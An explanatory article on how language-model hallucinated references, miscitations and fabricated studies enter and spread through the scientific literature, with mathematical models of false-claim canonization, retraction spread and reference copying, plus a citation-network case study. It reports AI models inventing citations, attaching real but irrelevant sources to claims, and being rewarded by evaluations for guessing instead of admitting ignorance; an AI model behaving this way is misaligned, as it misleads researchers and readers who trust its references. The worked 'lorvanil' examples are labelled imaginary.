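# How machine-generated falsehoods spread through citation networks and evidence bases

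## Citations, retractions and the kinds of machine-made falsehood

A citation links a statement in one document to another work that the author offers as its source. Researchers cite so that they don't have to prove everything again. For example, a cardiologist who writes that a drug lowers blood pressure can cite the trial that measured the effect. Millions of these links join scientific papers into a citation network, through which false statements can spread as easily as true ones.

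Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new source of false citations. Researchers use them to draft papers and find references, and some of the references the models produce are to works that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) that about 147,000 such references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. Models also cite real papers for claims those papers do not support, and they can write up entire studies that never took place.

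### What a citation does for its reader

Most readers do not open the cited work. They see a name, a year and perhaps a link, and assume somebody has checked the claim. Even a reader who clicks the link may read only the bibliographic record. In *OpenBioRQ*, a test of AI systems on unsolved biomedical questions, Jeong (2026) describes how a claim takes on the authority of the literature when the link works and the article exists, even though nobody has compared the claim with the article.

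Claims spread through the literature in stages. A trial reports a result. Other papers mention it in their introductions, often in a single clause that drops the trial's size and its caveats. Systematic reviewers then gather all the research on the question by a stated search method, read the full texts that look relevant and copy out the numbers. If the studies are alike enough, they pool the numbers into one estimate in a meta-analysis. A guideline panel reads the reviews and writes a recommendation, and the doctor who follows it has usually read neither the review nor the trial. Systematic reviewers routinely open the work they cite, but this is optional for someone writing an introduction. Zhao and colleagues note that authors and automated tools routinely build on earlier reference lists.

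### The records behind a reference

Anyone who checks a reference depends on a handful of databases, and publishers supply much of what these contain. When a publisher registers an article's DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent string that leads to the article's web page, it also deposits the title, authors, journal and date with the registration agency, which for most journals is Crossref. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's (NLM) index of biomedical literature, also takes its records from publishers. infoDOCKET's *Research Databases* (2016) carried NLM's announcement that it would no longer routinely correct these records, so a reader who spots an error in one has to write to the publisher.

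OpenAlex, a free index, assembles its records by machine from Crossref and other sources, and it is missing some real works. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked up model-written references there for *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They had to add a second stage of web searching because a real work that OpenAlex had not yet indexed looked the same as an invented one.

Google Scholar creates entries from reference lists as well as by crawling the web. If a paper cites an old report that no database holds, the report can still get a record, which is useful to historians. The same process creates citation-only entries for works that nobody wrote, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of them. In their audit, they accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed the same title cited consistently across several papers. This rule is sensible for obscure works, but an invented work would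 also pass if enough authors had copied the citation.

### What a retraction does

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers can no longer rely on a published paper, though some of its claims may still be true. The paper normally stays in place. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), guidance from a US standards body for publishers and libraries, reserves removal of the text for rare cases such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy, and even then the bibliographic record remains. According to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, the library tags the paper in PubMed as a retracted publication, tags the notice as a retraction notice and links the two, but does not distinguish honest error from misconduct.

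The warning reaches some readers better than others. In its 2019 guidelines, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, asked journals to link the notice to the paper and make the notice free to read. NISO lists ways that practice has differed: the notice and the paper share a single DOI, records are deleted instead of updated, and platforms display a paper's status inconsistently. A reader can therefore see the warning on one website and miss it on another. The notice may also take years to appear, and until then readers have no warning.

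Papers that already cite a retracted paper keep their reference lists and any conclusions that relied on it. PubMed and Crossref both record retractions, but Inera's *When does Edifix warn me about retractions and corrections*, a help page for reference-checking software, notes that a citing author may not have known about the retraction. COPE's 2025 revision, as summarized in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, gives editors grounds to retract a systematic review or meta-analysis whose conclusions rely on retracted content, but someone still has to notice that they do.

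### Three kinds of falsehood

Suppose an author wants to write that lorvanil, an imaginary drug, helps night-shift nurses sleep. A language model can supply false support for that claim in several ways. These are all called "hallucination", which obscures how much their later effects differ.

A language model may produce a reference to an article that doesn't exist, such as "Halvorsen and Ito (2021), Lorvanil and sleep duration in night-shift nurses". A later author can copy the entry and the sentence it supports, which makes the claim look better supported than it is. The article has no patients or results to add to a meta-analysis, and a team preparing one would ask a library for the full text, fail to get it and leave it out. Auditors generally identify this kind of falsehood by title. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares two large audits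 that counted a reference as suspect only if its title could not be matched in the major databases. A reference to a real article with a garbled author list therefore usually falls outside the category.

A miscitation attributes a claim to a real work that doesn't support it. Suppose lorvanil's only trial measured the reaction times of healthy students, and a paper cites it for sleep in nurses. The title is right and the link works, so when a later author copies the claim with its citation, checking that the source exists won't reveal the error. In a real case described by Jeong, a model stated that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, which was roughly correct, but attached the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Anyone who opens the cited paper can catch such an error, yet Zhao and colleagues describe miscitations as more common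 than nonexistent references and harder to detect.

A fabricated study is an actual paper with invented findings. It might report that 240 nurses took lorvanil or a placebo and that the drug added 41 minutes of sleep, when no nurse took either. A later author can copy anything from it that they could copy from an honest paper, including the numbers. Such papers long predate language models, and businesses called paper mills produce and sell them. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the 2025 guidelines list paper mills, fictitious authorship and undisclosed use of AI together as forms of misrepresentation that warrant retraction.

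The invented trial's numbers make it dangerous to a meta-analysis. In the simplest method, each trial's effect *y* receives a weight *w* = 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The pooled effect is the sum of all the *w* × *y* divided by the sum of all the *w*. Suppose three honest trials each find no change in sleep, with a standard error of 10 minutes, and the invented trial reports a change of 41 minutes, with a standard error of 5. Each honest trial gets a weight of 0.01, and the invented one gets 0.04. The invented trial moves the pooled effect from zero to 0.04 × 41 / 0.07, or about 23 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31. A random-effects model, which allows for real differences between trials, would give the invented one a smaller but still significant share of the weight. Whoever fabricates the trial also picks its standard error,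 and so its weight. The article by Halvorsen and Ito has no effect estimate or standard error, so it cannot be included in the calculation.

### Why language models invent references

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a huge body of text. This training favours plausible text, which is often but not always correct. References are easy to imitate. When asked for papers on a topic, a model working from memory generates each part of a reference from the parts before it, without looking anything up. It produces author names that are likely for the topic, then a likely year, a title typical of such authors, a journal that publishes such titles, and finally volume and page numbers.

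*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) reports an example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Asked for recent papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases, the model returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a year, a volume and ten pages. The article does not exist, but the journal is real, some of the surnames belong to marketing researchers, and the opening of the title echoes a real paper.

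Some references are much more likely to fail than others, and there is a mathematical reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the fact that any model that assigns probabilities to texts can double as a classifier. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors. Label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and invalid otherwise. They prove that

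err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid texts and random errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier does well and the model rarely misspells. Birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts of this sort, the share that a model gets wrong after its first stage of training should be at least the share that appear exactly once in the training text: if 20% of birthdays appear once, expect errors on at least 20%.

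Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references to publications, because publications tend to appear in the training text more than once. This holds better for famous papers than for the rest. Of the 100 references that Niimi obtained from GPT-4.1, 19 were wholly invented. Among the others, accuracy rose with the number of citations the real paper had (a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale), and above roughly 1,000 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. Niimi tested one model in one field and used citation counts as a proxy for appearances in the training text, but *GhostCite* (2026) reports a consistent pattern. Its share of invented references rose from about 28% among those dated 2000 to almost 99% among those dated 2025, as one would expect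 if recent papers seldom appeared in the training text.

A model can also get some parts of a reference right and others wrong. Chen and colleagues had nine fairly small open models write 108,000 references from memory. When asked for fifteen at a time, no model got the author list right in more than 14% of cases, though most models got titles and years right more often. The first two references in each list were the most accurate.

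Later training could in principle teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, and developers use those scores to choose between models. In their earlier preprint, they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

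### What changes when a model can search

A model with a search tool can send a query, open the results and copy a reference from a record, which makes it much less likely to cite a paper that doesn't exist. Jeong gave AI agents access to ten biomedical databases and checked the 4,863 citations they produced. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper, but an estimated 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. That estimate relied on a language model as the judge, and using one from a different family gave 10.6%, so the exact rate is uncertain. By either estimate, miscitation had become the main problem for these agents.

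Jeong contrasts this with mathematics, where *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that about 54% of references were fabricated, and treats the gap as a difference between fields. But the models in the mathematics study had no internet access, which may explain as much of the gap as the subject does. Consistent with this, *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that newer models, which are trained with search tools and rewarded for citing what they find, keep citing when those tools are switched off and they have no sources to draw on. In that study, newer models cited far more than older ones and produced more fake references per answer.

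Models with a search tool may still fill in citation details from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search switched on for the bibliographic details of 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field, and field accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. They interpreted this gap as a sign that the models still relied on memory. Slow indexing probably explains part of it, since accuracy on AI papers also dropped between 2025 and 2026, even for a model whose training data predated both years. After a second pass revised the entries against records fetched by identifier, mostly the publishers' own, 78.3% were fully correct.

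### Retracted papers as a guide to AI-fabricated ones

Machine-made falsehoods have been in the literature for only a few years, too short a time to observe many of them passing from paper to review to guideline. Retracted papers have been accumulating for decades, and each has a public retraction date, so later citations show whether an unreliable claim keeps spreading after a warning. Findings about retracted papers plausibly apply to AI-fabricated work because readers handle both in the same way. A fabricated trial gets a DOI and a PubMed record whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the same reviewers extract its numbers.

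The analogy is weaker for a nonexistent reference. There is no article to retract or record to tag, so a journal can only correct the paper that cited it.

Even for fabricated studies, citation estimates based on retracted papers may mislead, because they include only the papers somebody caught. Papers that attract attention tend to get more scrutiny, so retracted papers may have been cited more than the typical fabrication, which would make the estimates too high. But an undetected fabrication never receives a retraction notice, so it misses any reduction in citations that a notice brings, which could make the estimates too low. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

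People also wrote most of the retracted papers. Inventing a trial takes a person effort and puts their career at risk, and the invention is usually central to the paper. Language models make falsehoods easy to produce, and much of what they have added so far is spread thinly across papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the growth in untraceable references came mainly from papers in which only a small fraction of the references were affected. An editor who finds one invented reference among sixty may well correct the list without retracting the paper, so the paper won't appear in a study of retractions.

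## Mathematical models of how false claims spread and how retractions follow them

Counts of retracted papers can show that authors keep citing unreliable work, but not how a field came to believe it or why some authors never heard of the retraction. Several mathematical models offer explanations. One tracks a field's confidence in a claim as results come out, another tracks how news of a retraction spreads from person to person, and a third tracks how references pass from one paper's list to the next. The modelers had human error and fraud in mind, so some of their assumptions fit less well now that language models also write papers.

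### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

A field rarely accepts a claim because of one paper, so Nissen, Magidson and colleagues model a field that tests a claim repeatedly until it accepts or rejects it (*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, 2018). After acceptance, which they call canonization, researchers stop testing the claim and textbooks state it without alternatives. The tests need not be exact repeats. For example, biologists accepted that an enzyme called Dicer starts RNA interference, a process that silences genes, after experiments on flies, yeast, plants, mice and humans had each supported part of the claim.

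Every experiment in the model comes out positive or negative. The probability of a positive result is α, the false-positive rate, if the claim is false, and 1 − β, the power of the test, if it is true. All positive results are published, but only a fraction ρ of negative ones are, either because journals reject the rest or because nobody writes them up. Readers know α and β and reason correctly from the published results, except that they don't account for the unpublished negative ones.

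Their reasoning is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/α, and a negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). Nissen and colleagues often use the conventional values of α = 0.05 and a power (1 − β) of 0.8, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and a negative one by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Suppose readers start with even odds that lorvanil, the imaginary drug, helps nurses sleep. One positive trial raises their confidence to 94%. A negative trial then lowers it only to 77%, because it takes nearly two negative results to cancel a positive one.

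On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition. A positive result adds ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds, and a negative one takes away 1.56. For a false claim, the average change with each published result is

ω × 2.77 − (1 − ω) × 1.56, with ω = α / (α + (1 − α)ρ),

where ω is the share of published results that are positive.

Now suppose lorvanil does nothing and 100 teams test it. About 5 get a positive result by chance, and 95 get a negative one. If a tenth of the negative results are published, 34% of published results are positive and the average change is −0.06, so readers make almost no progress towards the truth, however many trials they read. If only 5% of negative results are published, the average change is +0.66, so each new publication nearly doubles the odds in favour of a drug that doesn't work. At 20%, the average change is −0.66, which roughly halves the odds. The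 average change is zero when about 9% of negative results are published.

Real fields may be close to that point. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative. Another five negative studies were published but presented as positive. The analysis covers only one set of drugs, and registered trials are unusual in leaving a record of what went unpublished, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

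Whether a field accepts a particular claim depends on luck as well as the average change, and luck matters more when the field is easily convinced. A field that starts from even odds and accepts claims at 90% confidence needs only one positive trial to accept a claim. If it publishes a fifth of its negative results, the model's equations give a false claim about a 28% chance of acceptance, even though the average result lowers confidence in it. With a threshold of 99.9%, the claim needs at least three positive results, and the chance falls to about 6%.

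Stricter standards of evidence help only when published results, on average, favor the truth. When too few negative results are published, the published results on a false claim tend to support it, so demanding more of them makes the error more likely. Nissen and colleagues found that with a false-positive rate of 25%, and with less than about 30% of negative results published, a stricter threshold made a false claim more likely to be accepted. True claims were almost always accepted.

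They also tried a version in which negative results become easier to publish as confidence in a claim grows, because such results are then surprising. In this version, false claims were accepted much less often. Something similar may have happened in evolutionary biology with the idea that symmetrical animals are more attractive as mates. The first papers all reported strong effects, and more and more negative findings appeared once the idea was established.

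### Adding invented results

Nissen and colleagues did not model fabrication. The closest case they modeled is p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. P-hacking raises the actual false-positive rate above the rate readers assume, but readers still multiply the odds that a claim is true by 16 after each positive result. With an actual rate of 25% and an assumed rate of 5%, the field in the model sometimes accepted false claims even when every negative result was published.

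The model can include fabricated trials in much the same way. If a share *f* of published results is fabricated and all the fabricated results are positive, the average change becomes *f* × 2.77 plus (1 − *f*) times the change without fabrication.

| Share of negative results in print | Average change, no fabrication | With 10% of publications fabricated | With 20% fabricated | Fabricated share at which the false claim starts to gain |
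|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.66 | +0.87 | +1.08 | already gaining |
| 10% | −0.06 | +0.22 | +0.50 | 2% |
| 20% | −0.66 | −0.31 | +0.03 | 19% |
| 100% | −1.34 | −0.93 | −0.52 | 33% |

A fabricated share of 19% may amount to very few papers. If 100 teams test lorvanil and a fifth of the negative results are published, the literature contains 5 positive trials and 19 negative ones. Adding six invented positive trials would raise the chance of acceptance at the 99.9% threshold from about 6% to roughly half. The effect would be similar if honest teams' true false-positive rate rose from 5% to about 10%.

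The example is simpler than a real literature. It assumes that the fabricated share stays constant, that nobody detects a fabrication, and that all the fabricated results support one claim. A paper mill that sold one fabricated trial on each of a thousand drugs would change the conclusion about few of them, although an obscure drug might have no negative results to offset its fabricated trial. The example also weights every result equally, which a meta-analysis would not.

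Nissen and colleagues describe some protections that their model leaves out. Researchers may abandon a doubtful claim before the field accepts or rejects it, and a false claim accepted as fact eventually conflicts with other facts. When an effect could go in either direction, chance errors should point both ways, and a meta-analysis would show the inconsistency. Fabricated results lack this inconsistency if their authors all favour the same direction.

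Nonexistent references add no results to this model, so they can shift belief only if readers mistake repeated mentions of a claim for separate evidence. This could happen in the citation network that the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced for a claim about a muscle disease.

### Why a retraction misses some of the people it concerns

After a journal retracts a paper, news of the retraction still has to reach the people who believed the paper. LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor argue in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* that a new finding interests almost anyone in a field, while its retraction interests only those who already know the finding. For example, a researcher is unlikely to tell a colleague that the lorvanil trial was fraudulent if the colleague has never heard of lorvanil.

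They turn this idea into a simulation. Each person is neutral, believes the false claim or knows about the retraction. In the basic version, one person starts out believing the claim, one starts out knowing about the retraction and everyone else is neutral. At each step, the computer picks a person at random and pairs them with one of their contacts. A believer always convinces a neutral contact. A person who knows about the retraction always corrects a believer, but has no effect on a neutral contact.

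If people never stop sharing what they know, the false belief eventually dies out in any network that connects everybody, though this can take a long time in a large population. At its peak, the false belief reached an average of 40% of people in populations of ten and 90% in populations of 1,000.

In another version, people lose interest and stop passing on a new belief after a limited number of steps. With 100 people and a limit of 400 steps, the results looked much like those with unlimited sharing. With a limit of 200, some false beliefs survived because their holders never met anyone who was still talking about the retraction. With a limit of 100, the retraction did not spread, and with a limit of 25, the false claim didn't either. Nobody in these simulations is stubborn or biased, so false beliefs can persist just because of who happens to meet whom.

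Time limits also explain the model's oddest result, that a delayed retraction can leave fewer believers at the end. Suppose any of the 100 people can meet any other, and one of them knows about the retraction. While only one other person believes the claim, each step has a 1 in 4,950 chance of pairing the two. Once 90 people believe it, the person who knows about the retraction meets a believer about once every 55 steps. If people share news for 200 steps, they may well stop sharing an early retraction before it reaches a believer, but a later one gets three or four chances to spread, and each person it reaches can then correct others.

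This is a poor argument for delaying a retraction. When sharing has no time limit, delay tends to increase both how many people ever believe the claim and how long they believe it. Even with a time limit, delay improves only what people believe at the end. Authors who relied on the false claim in the meantime will already have published papers that need correcting, which the simulation does not model.

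LaCroix and colleagues also varied where the retraction started, using small-world networks, in which people mostly know their neighbours' contacts but a few links reach further away. Retractions worked better when they started with the person who had introduced the false claim, because they could follow the claim along the same links and overtake it. A retraction that started with a random person took longer to reach people who held the false belief, and was more likely to go stale before it did.

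In networks with a few highly connected members, the researchers compared a retraction from the well-connected originator with one from the newest member. The originator's retraction again worked better, but the originator also had more contacts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being the source. They then split the population into two groups. When links within a group were 100 times as likely as links between groups, a retraction was less effective if it began outside the originator's group. Milder separation made little difference, and they could not explain why.

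Citation records suggest that distance between fields matters in practice. In *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, Woo and Walsh studied 2,123 retracted articles and the 94,871 articles that cited them, using a language-processing model to measure how far each citing article's field was from that of the retracted article. Citations made after the retraction tended to come from more distant fields, especially when the retracted paper was in a prestigious journal. This fits the idea that news of a retraction stays among people who know the topic. Woo and Walsh prefer the explanation that authors citing work outside their field rely on a journal's reputation instead of reading closely, but both explanations could be true.

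### Testing the retraction model on citation records

In the model, delaying a retraction helps only because the claim has spread more widely by then. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, therefore tested whether well-known papers lose a larger share of their citations after retraction than obscure ones do. The revised 2026 journal version has the same data and results, so the two versions count as one test.

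They compared each of 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with unretracted papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had received exactly the same number of citations by the retraction year. They used the citations that these 651,829 controls received over the next five years to estimate how many each retracted paper would have received had it not been retracted.

Papers with more citations before retraction lost more citations afterwards. In absolute numbers, every comparison between citation groups was statistically significant, but a paper expected to receive 100 citations can lose more than one expected to receive two. Measuring loss as a proportion of expected citations is fairer in this respect, but the evidence on that measure was weaker. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a significantly larger proportion than those with 1 to 8 (p = 0.03), but the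 group in between did not differ significantly from either. Memon and colleagues point out that the proportional measure has the opposite bias, since a paper expected to receive only one citation can easily lose 100% of its expected citations.

They also looked at news, social media and blog mentions during the 12 months around each retraction. Among 3,271 papers, each additional earlier citation was associated with about 0.2 more mentions. The time between publication and retraction made no significant difference once they accounted for citations and other factors. This is consistent with delay mattering only because it gives a claim time to become known.

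The result supports the link between a claim's reach and the success of its retraction, though other explanations remain. Researchers may have already doubted some of these papers, and the count does not separate authors who relied on a retracted paper from those who cited it as an example of a retraction. The study also did not examine whether a retraction works better when it comes from the original source, so support for that advice still comes from simulations.

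### Copied references and the evidence of misprints

A reference can also spread without anyone discussing the claim, because authors copy it from another paper's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used misprints to estimate how often this happens. Of about 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, 196 had an error in the volume, page number or year in a commercial citation index. Authors who make mistakes independently should mostly make different ones, since a four-digit page number can go wrong in thousands of ways. Yet there were only 45 different errors, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

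As a first estimate, suppose that each distinct error came from an author who looked at the original and that each repeat came from one who copied. Then 45 of the 196, or 23%, consulted the original. But copiers can introduce new errors as well, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model to allow for this. Each new author finds the reference in a paper that already cites the work. With probability *R* the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. In both cases the author adds a new misprint with probability *M*. With *N* citations in total, *T* misprinted ones and *D* distinct misprints, the long-run averages give

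R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D).

For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper this comes to 0.22. Because the first citations are likely to be accurate, a further correction lowers it to 0.17.

In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a larger study of twelve well-known physics papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated *R* at about 10% to 58% for individual papers. For the twelve papers together, they estimated it at around 18%, with a 95% probability that it was below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists.

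The index itself had introduced some of the repeated errors. In *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list reply with the same title as the original study, Stegmann (2002) looked up five papers that the index listed with the most common misprint and found that three had printed the reference correctly. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 supposed misprints against the papers themselves and found that 16 were correct, which they judged tolerable. Some authors had also repeated their own mistakes, and allowing for this raised the simple estimate from 23% to 29%.

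Some misprints are also easier to make than others. An article in The Scientist traced errors in citations to a 1970 biology paper that starts on page 680. The wrong page number 777 appeared in a few closely related articles that cited one another, which suggests copying, while 681 was scattered across unrelated fields, which is consistent with authors making the same slip independently. But independent slips can hardly account for the 78 identical errors in the physics example, because about 40% of all the misprints would have to take the same form by chance.

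The strongest objection is that copying a reference doesn't prove that someone hasn't read the work. Garfield (2007), in *A mathematical theory of citing*, a mailing-list exchange about a later paper by Simkin and Roychowdhury, noted that researchers often use a review to look up the details of a paper they read long ago. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), makes the same point. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously prove that copiers didn't read the original, and they count anyone who consulted a trusted database as a reader. Their figure is therefore better evidence about where authors get the text of a reference than about what they have read. ORI (2003), a newsletter from the US Office of Research Integrity, reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics estimated that 50% of citers read the original.

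It is also unclear how well the estimate applies to less famous papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury calculated that about four of the ten people who cite a paper with ten citations would have read it, because authors are more likely to come across a rarely cited paper directly. In *Status drives how we cite*, however, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their references and found that they knew the contents of highly cited papers better. The respondents said that 54% of all the references had little or no influence on their research choices. The chance that a reference had a major influence was about 6% for a work with one citation and 16% for a work with 1,000.

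Other studies also indicate that authors copy references, but they don't settle how often. *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, by Liang and Zhong, confirmed three routes by which identical errors spread: authors copy from a paper they also cite, copy from one they don't cite, or share a co-author with a paper that contains the error. When authors don't cite the paper they copied from, the citation network doesn't show where the error came from. In a survey for *GhostCite*, 39 of 94 authors said they copied BibTeX entries, the ready-made reference records that many scientists use, without checking them. Of 75 who answered a question about AI suggestions, 13 said they cited suggested papers without reading them. The samples are small and people may under-report bad habits, but unchecked copying is evidently still common.

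### Why authors would copy a reference to nothing

An author needs only the text of a reference to copy it. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) assume that authors are as likely to copy a misprinted citation as a correct one, because anyone who doesn't check won't see the error. The same reasoning applies to the invented lorvanil article by Halvorsen and Ito, which has an author, a title and a year, and is listed among real references in a published paper.

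An author who checks a misprinted reference can usually find the right paper and correct the details. But a search for Halvorsen and Ito finds no article. The author should then drop the reference, but may keep it if a citation-only entry in Google Scholar seems to confirm that it exists.

Another of Simkin and Roychowdhury's models shows how much those checks could matter. Each scientist picks three papers at random, cites them and copies a quarter of their references. If the literature stays the same size, an average of three later papers will pick a paper that contains an invented reference. Each copies the reference with probability 1/4, which makes an average of 0.75 new copies. Each of those leads to another 0.75 on average, and so on, for an average total of 3 copies beyond the original. If half of the would-be copiers looked for the work and dropped the reference, that total would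 fall by four fifths, to 0.6, because preventing a copy also prevents any copies made from it.

These numbers describe an idealised literature. Most invented references would spread less than the average, and a few would spread much more. The model reproduces the real distribution of citations. *Modelling Citation Networks* (2014) found that a separate model fitted high-energy physics papers best when it assumed that authors copied about 20% of the references in their main sources. But a good fit is weak evidence of copying, because a model in which already popular papers attract more citations can produce a similar distribution.

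There is some direct evidence that nonexistent references spread before ChatGPT was released. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one to papers dated 2019 and 2021. People either copied it from one another or took it from a common source.

### Where the comparison with epidemics fails

Commentators often describe misinformation as a virus, and LaCroix and colleagues borrow their basic method from models of disease. They caution that a contagion model suits beliefs that people adopt whole and without much thought, such as a colleague's remark that a drug relieves pain. It suits contested theories badly, because researchers weigh the evidence for them, hold them with varying confidence and sometimes argue back. By this standard, the model works better for a background claim in a paper's introduction than for the result of a meta-analysis, whose authors have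 read the trials.

Citing a claim also differs from catching a disease because authors go looking for references. Authors surveyed by Teplitskiy and colleagues had found about 58% of their references before or early in the project. They found the rest later, when much of the search is for support for choices already made. An author with a sentence to support may cite whatever turns up, and if the false paper did not exist, might well cite a different one for the same claim. Removing a source would then do less good than removing a virus, since authors would still look for support.

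Researchers may cite a paper without believing its claim, for example when they copy a reference out of habit, criticise the paper or mention it as an example of fraud. Citation counts can therefore overstate how many people a false claim has misled. They can also understate the number, because many people who read and believe a paper never cite it.

The contagion model also leaves out the journals, databases and search engines that reach thousands of researchers at once. LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that one of these services could keep announcing retractions indefinitely. In their model, a permanent source of corrections linked to everyone would eventually remove the false beliefs that otherwise survive when people lose interest.

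### What language models change

In Nissen and colleagues' model, every false positive requires somebody to run an experiment, so false results accumulate only as fast as people run experiments. A language model can write up a trial that no laboratory ran, so the six invented lorvanil trials take little work to produce. Language models could also make honest negative results easier to publish by helping to draft them. Several studies that Nissen and colleagues cite attribute much of publication bias to researchers who never write up their negative findings. With a tenth of negative results in print, the average change for a false claim is −0.06. If that share doubled while fabrications grew to 10% of publications, the change would be −0.31, so readers would be better off than before. Researchers may not use the tools this way, however, because negative results would still do little for their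 careers.

In the retraction model, people correct only those who already believe the claim, and they eventually stop talking about it. A chatbot need not follow either rule. It can repeat a retracted finding for as long as it is in service, including to people who have never heard of the finding. If it checks a current retraction database before answering, it can attach the warning every time and serve as the permanent source of corrections that LaCroix and colleagues propose. For a nonexistent reference, the closest thing to an original source is the first paper that listed it, which may be hard to identify.

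Language models make it harder to measure how often authors copy references from other papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury could treat identical errors as evidence of copying because two authors were unlikely to make the same error independently. But two authors who put similar questions to the same language model may receive the same invented reference without seeing each other's papers. Zhao and colleagues found signs that authors take real references from these models too. In papers with nonexistent references, even the valid references tended to be to more prominent authors than those in comparable papers. The copying model would need to include a source outside the citation network that many authors consult and that favours well-known work.

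Software can also look up every entry in a reference list, with far less effort than an author needs to find each paper by hand. In the misprint model, this would bring *R* close to 1 for the question of whether a work exists, but it would not catch miscitations.

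## Case studies that trace one claim through its citation network

Catching a miscitation requires opening the cited work and looking for the claim. A few researchers have done this for a whole literature, reading every paper they could find that repeats a single claim. Their case studies show how real claims spread, which mathematical modellers can only assume.

Researchers first search a database for papers that might state the claim. They read each paper, copy out the sentence that makes the claim and note which works it cites. They then draw a network in which each paper is a point and each citation used to support the claim is an arrow to the cited paper. Finally, they follow each chain of arrows to its end, which may be an experiment or dataset, a paper that states the claim without support, or a paper that doesn't contain the claim.

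Researchers often report the results as counts of citation paths, which are chains of one or more citations. Paths can multiply much faster than citations. Suppose a review cites four trials of lorvanil, the imaginary sleep drug, and ten later papers cite only the review. There are 14 citations but 54 paths: 4 from the review to the trials, 10 from the later papers to the review, and 40 from a later paper through the review to a trial. If each of the ten had cited one trial directly instead, there would be 14 citations and only 14 paths. A huge number of paths is therefore a sign that authors rely on intermediaries, and is a poor measure of how many of them checked the evidence.

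### Beta amyloid in a muscle disease

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a belief about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had called this likely or established, and the belief was guiding treatment trials.

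Greenberg screened 766 papers and found 242 that discussed beta amyloid or the molecules it comes from in this disease. A colleague checked his reading of 17% of them, including every paper with original data. By October 2007, the papers contained 675 citations about the claim, which formed 220,553 paths supporting it and 28 critical of it.

Only ten papers reported data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably described mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more, from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, reported that some of the same molecules also appear in regenerating muscle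 in other diseases.

Greenberg calls the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim citation bias. Of the 214 citations to the ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each. The laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers, though it cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times. Citation bias could mislead a field as badly as leaving negative results unpublished. If readers saw results in proportion to their citations, they would see a critical paper about 4% as often as a supportive one. In Nissen and colleagues' model, a false claim gains acceptance when fewer than about 9% of negative results reach readers.

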